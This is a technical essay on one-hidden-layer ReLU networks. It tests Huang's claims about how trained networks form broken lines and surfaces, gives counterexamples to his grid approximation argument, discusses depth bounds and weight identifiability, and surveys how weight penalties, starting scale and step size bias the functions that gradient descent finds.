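According to *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, starting weights and biases drawn in this way spread the knots evenly between −1 and 1, with a density of 1/4, and beyond that range the density falls off as 1/(4x²). Half of the knots therefore start between −1 and 1. A given knot has about a 4.5% chance of starting within 0.1 of either −1.5 or 1.5, so on average 0.4 of the nine knots in the first of these networks would start that close. Seven of the nine ended at those two places, so training must have moved most of the knots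 and stacked them on top of one another. The preprint also reports that knots in its own experiments moved during training towards the parts of the target that curve most. Huang's rule for merging units describes such a stack but doesn't explain why it forms.

### What "completely understood" covers

Corollary 3 states that, outside the exceptional case, every network that computes a given broken line has either a one-sided or a two-sided form, including any network that training finds. The proof assumes that each active unit is either global or makes one of the line's knots. This leaves out units that cancel. The pair σ(x − 0.7) − σ(0.7 − x) equals x − 0.7 for every x, so its two units are local but the line has no bend at 0.7. Six units that include this pair can compute the worked line:

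0.7σ(x + 2) − 0.7σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x − 0.25) + 3σ(x − 0.5) + σ(x − 0.7) − σ(0.7 − x).

Counting 0.7 as a knot with a slope change of zero closes the gap. A lemma by Dereich and Kassing contains the condition in this more general form, and it leads to an exact test for any one-input network on an interval. The network computes the line if and only if it has the right height and slope at the left end and, at every point inside the interval, the kinks of the units whose knots lie there add up to the line's change of slope. That change is zero wherever the line is straight, so the exceptional case needs no separate treatment.

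The claim that the network is "completely understood" is correct for one input, if it means that a person can read the function off the weights and say what each unit adds to it. Nobody could do this for ALVINN. A person can also tell which weight settings give the same function on the interval, so two training runs with very different weight files can be compared by their knots, kinks and directions.

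But the result is about lines and the weights that compute them. Its proof does not involve training, so it would hold equally for weights written by hand or found by random search. A network that fits a four-piece line must take one of Huang's forms, apart from any units that cancel out, and a network that does not fit the line is not a counterexample. The three runs therefore could not have contradicted the result, which makes them a weak test of the theory. They do show that plain gradient descent can reach such lines, although Huang reports neither a fitting error for them nor how many other runs he tried.

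The limit is clearer when the training data are a few points instead of a whole line. The points (0, 0), (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0) and (1, 1) all lie on the worked line. They also lie on the line

g(x) = −σ(x + 2) + 2σ(x + 1) − 2.5σ(x − 0.3) + 4.375σ(x − 0.6),

which has its knots at 0.3 and 0.6 and slopes of 1, −1.5 and 2.875. At x = 0.6 the worked line has a height of 0.2 and g has a height of −0.15. Both networks have zero loss and both are one-sided, so Corollary 3 applies equally to either and gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

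Adding units quickly increases the number of knot arrangements that can fit the data exactly. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* proves that every arrangement in which no straight piece contains more than one data point allows infinitely many parameter settings with zero loss. For four points and nine units, its formula gives 210 such arrangements.

The preprint also has a theorem that, unlike Corollary 3, is specifically about training. If at least one unit is active on all the data, the gradient of the squared error is zero exactly when each straight piece is the least-squares fit to the data points on that piece. This rules out many broken lines as stopping points for gradient descent. It does not distinguish the worked line from g, because both pass through every point and so fit each piece perfectly.

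The path that training takes from its starting weights determines which of these lines the network learns. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, found that changing the relative size of the starting weights in the two layers can turn a smooth fit into straight segments with bends clustered at the data points.

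## Several inputs: what one hidden layer can and cannot form

With two inputs, the graph of a one-hidden-layer network is a surface made of flat pieces, and each knot is a line instead of a point. The weights still show where every fold lies and how sharp it is, so a lot of the one-input theory still applies. But each unit's fold runs across the entire input space and is equally sharp everywhere, so the network cannot form many ordinary surfaces exactly. Huang overlooks this limit in Theorem 10, the main approximation theorem of the 2024 paper. The theorem's conclusion that one hidden layer can approximate any smooth function is correct, but the construction he gives does not produce such an approximation.

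### One fold for each unit

A unit with inputs x and y contributes vσ(w₁x + w₂y + b) to the output. This contribution is zero on one side of the line w₁x + w₂y + b = 0 and a tilted plane on the other. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with n inputs it is a hyperplane, a flat set with n − 1 dimensions.

The unit 3σ(x + 2y − 1), for example, is flat on one side of the line x + 2y = 1. On the other side, its slope is 3 in the x direction and 6 in the y direction. The change in slope, (3, 6), is perpendicular to the line and the same at every point along it. Its size is |v|·‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the input weight vector. Here that is 3√5, or about 6.7. The fold strength is v‖w‖, and its sign shows whether the surface folds upward or downward. It corresponds to the kink v|w| of a unit with one input.

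In *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer*, Huang proves a converse. If a continuous function is linear on each side of a hyperplane and we know its piece on one side, the piece on the other side is determined by a single number, the output weight of a unit on that hyperplane. The two pieces have to agree everywhere on the hyperplane, so only the slope across it is free. To prove this, Huang slices the surface at right angles to the fold. Each slice is a one-input graph with one bend, which is the same in every slice.

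This gives an exact test, like the one for broken lines. On a square, or any other domain without dents or holes, a one-hidden-layer network can compute a continuous piecewise linear function if and only if the folds lie on finitely many hyperplanes and each hyperplane has one fold strength along its whole length. The condition is enough because subtracting one unit of the right strength for each hyperplane removes every fold and leaves a single linear function. That function has n slopes and a height, and n + 1 global units can supply it.

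An engineer can read the folds off the weights without knowing what they mean. A ReLU network with ALVINN's 960 inputs and four hidden units would have four folds and at most 16 regions. But the direction of each fold would have 960 components, and the engineer would still have to work out which changes in a picture of a road move the input across the fold.

### Where two folds cross

Two crossing hyperplanes divide the space around them into four regions. Let s be the network's linear function where neither of the two units is active, and let z₁ and z₂ be the units' totals. The four pieces are then:

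| Active units | Linear piece |
|---|---|
| neither | s |
| only unit 1 | s + v₁z₁ |
| only unit 2 | s + v₂z₂ |
| both | s + v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ |

The last piece equals the second plus the third minus the first, so any three pieces determine the fourth. If the folds lie on x = ½ and y = ½, and the pieces are 0 at the bottom left, 2x − 1 at the bottom right and 4y − 2 at the top left, then the piece at the top right must be 2x + 4y − 3.

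Huang calls this the "continuity restriction" and derives it from geometry. The fourth piece must meet its two neighbours along the two lines that bound it, and two crossing lines determine a plane. The argument applies to any continuous function with four flat pieces around a crossing, whether or not a network computes it. This saves work for someone building a network by hand, because the fourth piece needs no extra unit, but they can't choose that piece.

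Huang combines the restriction with what he calls ordered regions, which generalise the left-to-right order of knots. The regions form a sequence in which each step crosses one hyperplane and activates one more unit, while the earlier units stay active. The strips between parallel lines are the simplest example. Each new unit is inactive on all the earlier regions, so the pieces can be set in order, with one output weight for each, as in the one-input construction. A sequence of ζ regions takes ζ + n units, including n + 1 for the first piece.

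One sequence of parallel strips cannot divide a square into small regions, because every strip runs from one edge to another. Huang therefore uses several sequences in different directions and relies on the continuity restriction for the regions that belong to none of these sequences.

### A grid that cannot form xy

Huang's main construction uses a grid that divides each side of the n-dimensional unit cube into M equal parts. This takes n(M − 1) hyperplanes and makes Mⁿ cells. With n + 1 global units added, the network has nM + 1 units. On a square with M = 10, it has 21 units for 100 cells. The builder can choose pieces only in the 19 cells of the bottom row and left column, and the continuity restriction fixes the other 81. Huang remarks that the result "seems to be unreasonable" because so few pieces determine the rest, but he dismisses the worry, arguing that each region has its own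 combination of hyperplanes to shape its piece.

He then moves from functions with flat pieces to smooth functions, whose slopes vary continuously. According to his Lemma 6, a continuous function that is linear on every region of an arrangement of hyperplanes can come as close as desired to any smooth function if the regions are small enough. In Theorem 10 he applies this to the grid and claims that a network of about nζ^(1/n) + 1 units can approximate any smooth function, where ζ is the number of cells in the grid.

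The product xy on the unit square is a counterexample to the lemma and to the grid construction. The following check does not come from a published source, but it needs only arithmetic. If s is linear on a rectangular cell, its values at the corners satisfy

s(top right) − s(bottom right) − s(top left) + s(bottom left) = 0.

Add up these equations for all the cells of a grid. Every corner inside the square appears in four cells, twice with a plus and twice with a minus, and corners along the edges cancel in pairs. Only the corners of the whole square remain:

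s(1,1) − s(1,0) − s(0,1) + s(0,0) = 0.

For xy, the same expression is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The errors at the four corners have to make up this difference of 1, so at least one of them is ¼ or more, however fine the grid is.

Huang measures error by an average over the square instead of the largest error, but the theorem still fails under this measure. The units that make the grid each depend on x or y alone, and the global units add a plane, so the output always has the form g(x) + h(y). The closest function of this form to xy, by root-mean-square error, is the plane x/2 + y/2 − ¼. It differs from xy by (x − ½)(y − ½). This difference averages to zero along every horizontal and vertical line, so adding a function of x or y can only increase the error. A grid network with thousands of folds therefore does no better on xy than this plane, which has a root-mean-square error of 1/12, or about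 8% of the range of xy, and a largest error of ¼.

The network's slopes cannot match those of xy. The slope of xy in the x direction equals y, so it rises from 0 at the bottom of the square to 1 at the top. In the network, crossing a horizontal fold changes only the slope in the y direction, so the slope in the x direction stays the same all the way up a column of cells.

The proof of Lemma 6 mishandles how errors add up. Huang constructs the approximation cell by cell. He uses new values of the target where a cell leaves him a choice, and elsewhere lets the neighbouring cells determine the piece. He argues that the error stays small if the cells are small. For xy, each cell of side 1/M has a mismatch of only 1/M² between its corners, but there are M² cells, so the mismatches add up to 1 for every M. If the construction matches xy at the grid points along the bottom and left edges, where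 xy is 0, the network outputs 0 everywhere, including at (1, 1), where it should output 1.

Huang's count of nM + 1 units is correct for a narrower claim, that this many units can compute any continuous function that is linear on every cell of the grid. So few units are enough because there are few such functions.

### Folds in many directions

Turning the grid by 45 degrees is enough to approximate xy, because

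xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

Each term depends on a single number, so the one-input construction works for it. Nine folds along lines where x + y is constant divide the range of x + y into ten equal parts, and nine more do the same for x − y. These 18 folds and three global units give the network 21 units, as many as the upright grid with 100 cells. A broken line through points 0.2 apart lies above the curve ¼u² by at most 0.2²/16 = 0.0025. The two terms have opposite signs, so their errors partly cancel, and the network's error is never more than 0.0025, compared with at least 0.25 somewhere for the upright grid.

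A function that depends only on one weighted sum of the inputs, as (x + y)² does, is called a ridge function. Parallel folds can approximate a continuous ridge function as closely as desired on a bounded domain. More complicated targets need more directions. For example, x²y is a sum of three ridge functions:

x²y = ⅙(x + y)³ − ⅙(x − y)³ − ⅓y³.

Any polynomial of degree d in two inputs is a sum of ridge functions in at most d + 1 directions. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a square as closely as desired (the Weierstrass approximation theorem), so one-hidden-layer networks can too. The argument extends to more inputs.

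The broad conclusion of Theorem 10 is therefore true, and it was known long before Huang's work. *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (Averkov et al., 2025) traces it to work published in 1993. Huang mentions earlier proofs for other activation functions, which obtain ridge functions from the Fourier or Radon transform, two ways of breaking a function into simpler parts. He says his own construction differs in principle because it can also explain the solutions that training finds. The flaw in the grid argument matters because a different proof of universal approximation establishes the conclusion but does not supply the explanation of trained networks that Huang wanted from his own.

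### Huang's training runs with two inputs

Huang compared the theory with three trained networks, each with 20 hidden units. He chose the starting weights as in the one-input runs and ran back-propagation for 4,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The training points were 0.1 apart in each direction on the unit square. He defined relative error as the root-mean-square error at these points divided by the range of the target.

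| Target | Relative error, order of magnitude | Global units | Form of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16(x³ + y³) + 3 | 10⁻³ | 3 | function of x plus function of y |
| sin 3(x + y + 1) + 3 | 10⁻² | 7 | function of x + y |
| (x − 0.6)² + (y − 0.3)² | 10⁻² | 3 | function of x plus function of y |

In the network for the cubic target, Huang finds two sequences of four folds that cross like grid lines. Two of the eight units face the opposite way from the others in their sequence, which his theory allows. He treats three other units as global, although one is inactive in a small part of the square. For the other two targets, the folds form a less regular pattern, which he divides into several grid-like patches. One small triangle in the third network belongs to no patch, and he obtains its piece from its neighbours using the continuity restriction.

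These descriptions show that Huang's principles can account for the arrangements of folds in three trained networks, but they don't test Theorem 10. Two of the targets have the form g(x) + h(y), which an upright grid can approximate. The sine target does not, and building the grid network for it would have shown this limitation. Its corner sum is sin 9 − 2 sin 6 + sin 3, or about 1.11, so any upright grid is wrong by at least about 0.28 somewhere, while the target varies by only 2. Huang trained a network instead, and training can rotate the folds. Parallel folds along lines of constant x + y are enough to approximate this target.

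None of the three targets needs folds in more than two directions, so the runs do not show how well his principles describe a network that has to combine many directions, as a network with several inputs generally must.

### Folds that stop

Approximation hides a second limit, which appears when we ask a network to compute a function exactly. The standard example is max(0, x₁, x₂), the largest of zero and the two inputs. (Papers on this question number the inputs because they soon need many of them.) Its graph has three flat pieces and three folds:

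- between the pieces 0 and x₁, along x₁ = 0 where x₂ is negative
- between the pieces 0 and x₂, along x₂ = 0 where x₁ is negative
- between the pieces x₁ and x₂, along x₁ = x₂ where both are positive

All three folds stop at the origin. Suppose a one-hidden-layer network computed this function in some neighbourhood of the origin. Just above the origin, the surface folds across the line x₁ = x₂, so the network must have at least one unit whose hyperplane is that line. Together, these units fold the surface equally on both sides of the origin. But the function is flat below the origin, and units on other lines cannot undo the fold there, because each of those lines meets x₁ = x₂ at no more than one point. So no one-hidden-layer network can compute the function near the origin, however many units it has. *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement* (Grillo et al., 2025) credits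 this result to Mukherjee and Basu, who published it in 2017. A network with one hidden layer can still approximate the function as closely as desired on a bounded domain.

A second hidden layer makes the exact computation easy:

max(0, x₁, x₂) = σ(σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂)).

The first two terms inside the outer unit add up to x₂. The third adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the larger of x₁ and x₂. The outer unit replaces a negative sum with 0. At (−1, −2), for example, the terms add up to 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. The outer unit can stop a fold because it is inactive on part of the input space, which removes the folds there.

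This example bears on an open problem at the end of Huang's 2024 paper. He asks whether global units, ordered regions and the continuity restriction can together cover all the regions of an arbitrary arrangement of hyperplanes. If so, he writes, the training solutions for several inputs "would be completely understood". If not, other mechanisms may remain undiscovered, or the network may have an "intrinsic deficiency in its expressive capability".

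If covering the regions means that the network can produce every continuous function that is linear on each of them, we can test this for lines in a plane by counting free numbers. When k lines cross at a point, such a function has 2k + 1 free numbers near the crossing: its value there and its slope along each of the 2k half-lines. A network with folds on these lines has k + 3, three for a plane and one fold strength for each line. For two lines both counts are 5, so the network can produce every such function. For three lines the function has 7 free numbers and the network has 6, so the network cannot produce them all.

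The answer is therefore no when three lines meet at a point inside the square. For example, the function max(0, x − ½, y − ½) is linear on each of the six regions made by x = ½, y = ½ and x = y, but no network with one hidden layer can form it. The answer is yes when no more than two lines meet at any point, because the continuity restriction then forces each fold to keep its strength at every crossing. Three folds in a trained network will rarely meet at exactly one point, so the exact test from the start of this section applies to nearly all such networks. The deficiency Huang suspected is in the functions that one hidden layer can form.

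Researchers have made rapid progress on a separate question: how many hidden layers an exact computation needs. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (Hertrich et al., 2021) explains why the maximum is the hardest case. Every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a weighted sum of maxima of n + 1 linear functions, so a depth that suffices for these maxima suffices for every such function. A network can find the largest of 2ᵏ numbers with k hidden layers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the winners in pairs, until one remains.

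For years, nobody knew whether the tournament was the best possible method. In early 2025, Grillo and colleagues noted that it was still unknown whether two hidden layers were enough to compute max(0, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß et al., 2026) proved that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of up to 12 numbers, and therefore every continuous piecewise linear function of up to 11 inputs. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) reports that nobody has found a function that needs more than two. One hidden layer, by contrast, cannot compute every continuous piecewise linear function of even two inputs.

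Wang and Basu independently found two-layer formulas for the maximum of up to eight numbers, and they explain how the search works. The building blocks have the form max(A, B), where A and B are sums of maxima of two inputs. The first hidden layer computes the pairwise maxima and the second computes the outer one. Swapping inputs doesn't change their maximum, so a formula that treats all inputs alike needs checking only where x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ x_N. The maximum there is x₁, which turns the search into a system of linear equations for the weights. For eight numbers, their system has 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns. Few people would call the resulting formula an explanation, although it can be proved correct.

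### Recovering the weights from the function

Each hidden unit creates a fold in the network's graph, so someone who can run the network but cannot open its file may be able to reconstruct its hidden weights. They can move the input along a straight line until the output's slope changes, which gives a point on a fold. The difference between the slopes on the two sides gives the fold's direction and strength. For instance, if the slopes change from (0, 0) to (3, 6) at the point (1, 0), the fold lies on x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.

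The unit's scale and the direction it faces remain unknown. The scale never affects the output. The direction is unknown because 3σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) and 3σ(1 − x₁ − 2x₂) make the same fold, but the rest of the function usually determines it. Reversing a unit leaves over the linear function v(w·x + b) and, as with one input, the output can stay the same only if the leftovers of all the reversed units add up to a constant. This cannot happen if the slopes v·w of the different units are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them adds up to zero unless every coefficient is zero. The function then determines the hidden weights, apart from the order and scale of the units.

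Ramakrishnan gives an example with two inputs in which the leftovers do cancel:

σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6 = σ(2 − x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10.

All three units have reversed direction. Their slopes (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero, so only the output bias has to change to compensate. Ramakrishnan presents the example as a counterexample to a published lemma, which implies that the function determines this network's weights up to order and scale. However, the example is fragile, like the one-input coincidence.

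Deep networks are harder because a unit's boundary can bend where it crosses the folds of earlier layers. Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used the geometry of these boundaries to reconstruct weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, built on this approach. They proved that every arrangement of layers with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has weight settings that the function determines up to order and scale, and that the same holds for all sufficiently close settings. Earlier results, including Phuong and Lampert (2020), required layers that never become wider from input to output, or hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

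The weights of a deep network cannot always be recovered from its function, even when the network has no superfluous units. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which removing any unit changes the function, yet the weights can vary continuously without changing it. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) describes equivalences that span at least three layers, which an analyst would miss by examining one layer at a time.

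Recovery also depends on how much of the function is visible. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier et al., 2021) proves that agreement on a limited domain can be enough, but only if the networks meet certain conditions. With one hidden layer, global units are an obstacle, partly because they leave no fold inside the domain. Also, reversing another unit changes the output by a plane, and with two inputs, adjusting three global units can usually cancel that change. Huang's network for the sine target has seven units that are active on the whole unit square, so its outputs there do not determine which way its other units face.

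## Which solution gradient descent picks

A network with more units than it needs can fit a handful of data points in infinitely many ways, but each training run ends on one function. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to end on some functions that fit the data rather than others, without any instruction to do so. Researchers have worked out parts of this bias mathematically for networks with one hidden layer. The bias depends on whether training penalises large weights, the size of the initial weights, and the size of the training steps.

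The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) are enough to show the problem. Joining the dots gives a line with slopes 0, 1 and 2, which bends at 1 and at 2:

f₁(x) = σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2).

Another line stays at 0 until x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2:

f₂(x) = 2σ(x − 1.5).

Both lines pass through all four points, so both have zero loss. Their slopes also change by the same total amount, 1 + 1 for the joined line and 2 for the one-bend line. But at x = 1.5, the joined line has a height of 0.5 and the one-bend line has a height of 0.

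### The smallest weights that fit

Developers often use weight decay, which adds a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. It favours functions that a network can compute with small weights. If the bias is not penalised, a single unit vσ(wx + b) adds ½(v² + w²) to the penalty. Rescaling can change v and w but not the size of the unit's kink, which is |vw|. The penalty is smallest when v and w are equal in size, and it then equals |vw|. For example, the unit 2σ(x − 1.5) has its smallest penalty, 2, when v = w = √2.

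So the cheapest way to make a bend costs as much as the slope changes there. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, extended this to whole functions of one input. They proved that the smallest possible cost of computing a function f is the larger of two numbers:

- the total change of slope, with upward and downward bends both counted as positive
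- the size of f′(−∞) + f′(∞), the sum of the slopes at the far left and the far right

The second number accounts for functions such as f(x) = x, which has no bends but still needs two units, σ(x) − σ(−x), at a cost of 2. Both numbers equal 2 for the joined line and the one-bend line, so these tie for the lowest cost of any line through the four points.

In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) describes every function in such a tie, for networks with an extra straight-line term that isn't penalized. Hanin compares the slopes of the joined line on either side of each data point. If the slope rises at two neighbouring points, the function between them can be any line that curves upward, within limits set by the neighbouring segments. If it rises at one point and falls at the next, the function must be straight between them. In the example, the slope rises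 at both 1 and 2, so the function is fixed to the left of 1 and to the right of 2. Between them, the one-bend line is its lower limit and the joined line is its upper limit, so its height at 1.5 can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

When several functions fit the data with equally small weights, different training runs can reach different ones. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on the same ten points, with a very small weight penalty. Both reached the lowest possible cost, but they computed different functions. How much this matters depends on the spacing of the data. Hanin proves that if m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 come from a function whose slope never exceeds L, every smallest-weight fit stays within 2L/m of that function. With 100 points and slopes of at most 2, the error is at most 0.04, whichever of these fits training reaches. The guarantee requires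 noiseless labels and the smallest possible weights. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent finds such weights.

Penalising the biases as well breaks the tie. In its lowest-penalty form, a unit then has a penalty of |v|√(w² + b²), which is its kink multiplied by √(1 + x²), where x is the position of the knot. The penalty is √2 + √5, or about 3.65, for the joined line and 2√3.25, or about 3.61, for the one-bend line. Merging the two bends lowers the penalty slightly because √(1 + x²) is smaller at 1.5 than the average of its values at 1 and 2.

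Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that the fit with the smallest penalty is always unique. It also has the fewest possible bends, except that when six or more consecutive points all curve the same way, a line with more bends may have a smaller penalty. Their theorems again allow an unpenalised straight-line term, but the one-bend line doesn't use it. Since no other line with a single bend passes through the four points, it is the fit with the smallest penalty.

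The preference can be very weak, and it depends on where zero lies on the x-axis, which is often arbitrary. If all four points move 100 units to the right, the one-bend line still has the lower weight penalty, but only by about 0.0000002 out of a total of roughly 200. Such a small difference could hardly drive training from one line to the other.

Boursier and Flammarion also tried both penalties on networks with 200 hidden units. The trained function had two bends, the minimum for their data, when the penalty included the biases. When it left them out, the bends were scattered and part of the graph looked almost smooth. They add that both penalties give few bends when the starting weights are small.

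### Large starting weights

If a unit starts with v = w = 100 and fitting the data requires its slope vw to change by 1, changing v by 0.01 is enough. If v and w start at 0.01, they have to grow about a hundredfold to produce a slope of 1. With large starting weights, a network can therefore fit the data while every weight stays close to its starting value and the knots, at −b/w, hardly move. Researchers call this lazy training, or the kernel regime.

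The preprint *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* finds that, as a consequence, the bends in a one-input network's function stay where the random start put them. Training adjusts only how sharp they are, so the curvature spreads over many small bends, and in a very wide network the result looks like a smooth curve. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, find that among all functions that fit the data, training such a network picks nearly the one whose difference from the starting function has the smallest total squared curvature, with the curvature weighted according to how the programmer draws the starting values. The gap between the trained function and this one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n units. For one uniform way of drawing the starting values, the result is the natural cubic spline, the curve that a thin flexible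 strip would take if pinned at the data points.

For the four points, the natural cubic spline has a height of 0.35 at x = 1.5, so it agrees with neither line.

| Function through the four points | Height at 1.5 | Total slope change | Slope change weighted by √(1 + x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined line | 0.5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| One-bend line | 0 | 2 | 3.61 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.4 | 4.43 |

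The spline has a larger total slope change than either line because it dips slightly below zero between the first two points and must turn further to come back up. A wide network that starts with large weights therefore doesn't end on a smallest-weight function, whether or not the definition of "smallest-weight" penalizes biases. Squared curvature is larger for one sharp bend than for many gentle bends that add up to the same slope change, while total slope change is equal for both.

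At intermediate starting scales, the preprint reports the same clustering of bends at the data points as Williams and colleagues, and a function close to the joined line. Changing the starting scale can therefore move a real run's prediction at x = 1.5 from about 0.35 to about 0.5, even with the same data and loss.

### Small starting weights

When the weights start very small, the units' weight vectors change direction before they grow in length. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) describes this precisely for networks with one hidden layer and infinitely small training steps.

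At the start of training, the network's output is close to zero, so the error at each point is approximately its label y. If the bias counts as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, the update to each unit's input weights is proportional to the unit's output weight times the average of y·(x, 1) over all the data, with points where the unit is inactive counted as zero. The output weight is tiny, but so are the input weights, so their direction changes quickly while their length stays near zero. Units can usually settle in only a small number of directions.

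The four-point example has only one such direction. The two points with y = 0 contribute nothing, and the other two contribute (2, 1) and 3·(3, 1) = (9, 3), so the average over the four points is (2.75, 1). A unit pointing this way has its knot at −1/2.75, or about −0.36, to the left of all the data. Every unit with a positive output weight that is active at x = 2 or x = 3 turns towards this direction, wherever its knot started. Units with negative output weights turn away until they are inactive at both points.

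The aligned units then grow together and act like a single unit. The straight line that best fits all four points is x − 0.5, which is negative at x = 0, so the group becomes inactive there on its way towards that line. The best line for the remaining three points is negative at x = 1, so the group becomes inactive there too. It can fit the last two points exactly with 2σ(x − 1.5). This unpublished calculation assumes that the units keep moving together, but it suggests that a network with very small starting weights will end on the one-bend line, even without a penalty on the weights or biases.

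Boursier and Flammarion prove how the whole process unfolds for a different data set, in which it ends badly. One example that meets their conditions is the V-shaped set (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1). Two units can fit it, with σ(1.056x + 0.05) + σ(0.05 − 1.056x). Training from small weights never finds this solution and goes through three stages instead:

1. All units with positive output weights, apart from any that are inactive on all the data, line up in a single direction, in which they are active at all three points. This stage lasts a time proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the starting scale, so a start at one millionth takes only twice as long as a start at one thousandth.
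2. The aligned units grow together until they nearly form the best straight line through the points. Here that line is flat, at a height of 0.7.
3. The weights settle on that line exponentially fast, and the loss stays at 0.09.

To improve on the flat line, the network would have to lower its output at x = 0 and raise it at the ends. A unit with a negative output weight could lower the middle, but any unit active at 0 is also active at one of the ends, where it would do at least as much harm as good. Such units therefore never grow. The theorem holds for any number of units and unlimited training time. Earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss assumed a smooth activation function or infinite data.

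With small starting weights, the hidden units adapt to the data but line up along only a few directions, and if those are the wrong ones, training cannot correct them. Large starting weights avoid this problem, and training then provably reaches zero loss in a wide enough network, but the hidden units learn almost nothing about the data.

Stopping at a straight line can be an advantage when the labels are noisy. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) study data that follow a linear rule plus random errors. They prove that once the number of examples exceeds roughly d³ log d for d input variables, a network of any width that starts from small weights ends close to the ordinary least-squares fit. It does not fit the noise, even when it has enough units to fit every label. The theorem includes an unspecified constant factor,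 so it does not give a usable threshold. With few examples, if the input vectors are all at right angles to one another, the number of possible directions grows like 2ⁿ for n examples, and the units can stay spread out.

Early alignment could also explain why knots stacked up in Huang's one-input runs. But his starting weights were not small, so the theorem does not cover those runs.

### What the step size rules out

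The starting-scale theory above assumes very small steps. Real training takes larger steps, which prevent it from settling where the loss curves too sharply. Take a single weight θ whose loss is ½h(θ − θ*)², where h is the curvature and θ* is the minimum. A step with learning rate η multiplies θ − θ* by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 15, each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum, half as far away. With h = 30, each step doubles the distance. Training can settle only if h is at most 2/η, which is 20 here. With many weights, the same limit applies to the curvature in the steepest direction.

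In 2021, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, turned this limit on the weights into a limit on the function. They studied one-input networks that fit the data exactly, with half the mean squared error as the loss, and proved that the curvature in the steepest direction is at least 1 plus twice a weighted total slope change. Since it can't exceed 2/η, a function on which training settles must satisfy

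weighted total slope change ≤ 1/η − ½.

The weight of a bend at x is the smaller of two values, one calculated from the data to its left and the other from the data to its right. If a share P of the data lies to the left of x, with mean x̄, the left-hand value is P²(x − x̄)√(1 + x̄²). The right-hand value uses the share and mean of the data to the right, with x̄ − x in place of x − x̄. The weight is usually largest near the middle of the data, falls towards the edges and is zero beyond them.

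At x = 1.5 in the four-point example, half the data lie to the left with a mean of 0.5, so the left-hand value is ¼ · 1 · √1.25, or about 0.28. The right-hand value is 0.67. The weight is the smaller of the two, 0.28, which gives the one-bend line a weighted total of 0.56. The bound excludes this line only for learning rates above about 0.94.

The joined line bends exactly at data points, where the theorem does not apply. A separate version covers that case, but it has an extra term that is small only when the network has few spare units for its number of examples. Moving the bends inward, to 1.1 and 1.9, gives another fit with a height of 0.4 at x = 1.5 and a weighted total that is also 0.56. The bound therefore does not break this tie, much like the smallest-weight theorem.

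The bound does exclude wild functions. If a spike of height 1 is added to the one-bend line, starting at 1.4, peaking at 1.5 and ending at 1.6, the new line still passes through all four points. But its slope changes by 10, −18 and 10, and its weighted total is about 10.6. Training can settle on it only if the learning rate is below 0.09, so at 0.1 it is not a stable end point for any starting weights. The bound would not exclude a spike to the right of x = 3 at any learning rate, because bends outside the data have no weight in the total.

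Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network until it was close to a minimum, then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and training eventually settled on a different function that fitted the same points more smoothly. When the step size is very small, the bound barely restricts the function. Huang's one-input runs used a step size of 0.002, which allows a weighted total of up to 499.5 if his loss was also half the mean squared error, so the step size is unlikely to explain the simple lines he found.

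### Noisy labels and more inputs

The theorem of Mulayoff and colleagues requires an exact fit, which is undesirable when the labels contain random errors. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement for networks with one input in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024). They first showed that an exact fit to noisy labels must be sharp, so gradient descent can't settle on one unless the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² for n examples, however many units the network has. A fixed learning rate therefore stops a network from memorising the noise in a large data set.

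They then bound the weighted total slope change much as before, with extra terms for the noise and the remaining error. From this they prove that, for new inputs away from the edges of the data, the mean squared error against the true function falls roughly as n^(−4/5), so ten times as many examples cut it by a factor of about six. This is nearly the best rate any method can achieve for functions with a limited total slope change, and lazy training provably cannot match it. In their experiments, larger steps gave lines with fewer bends. The error was lowest at an intermediate step size because very large steps gave functions too simple for the data.

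The guarantee applies only if the training loss falls below the noise level, which a developer can check only by training the network. Qiao and colleagues report that the loss fell this far in their experiments, but they don't prove that it always does under gradient descent or say how many steps it will take.

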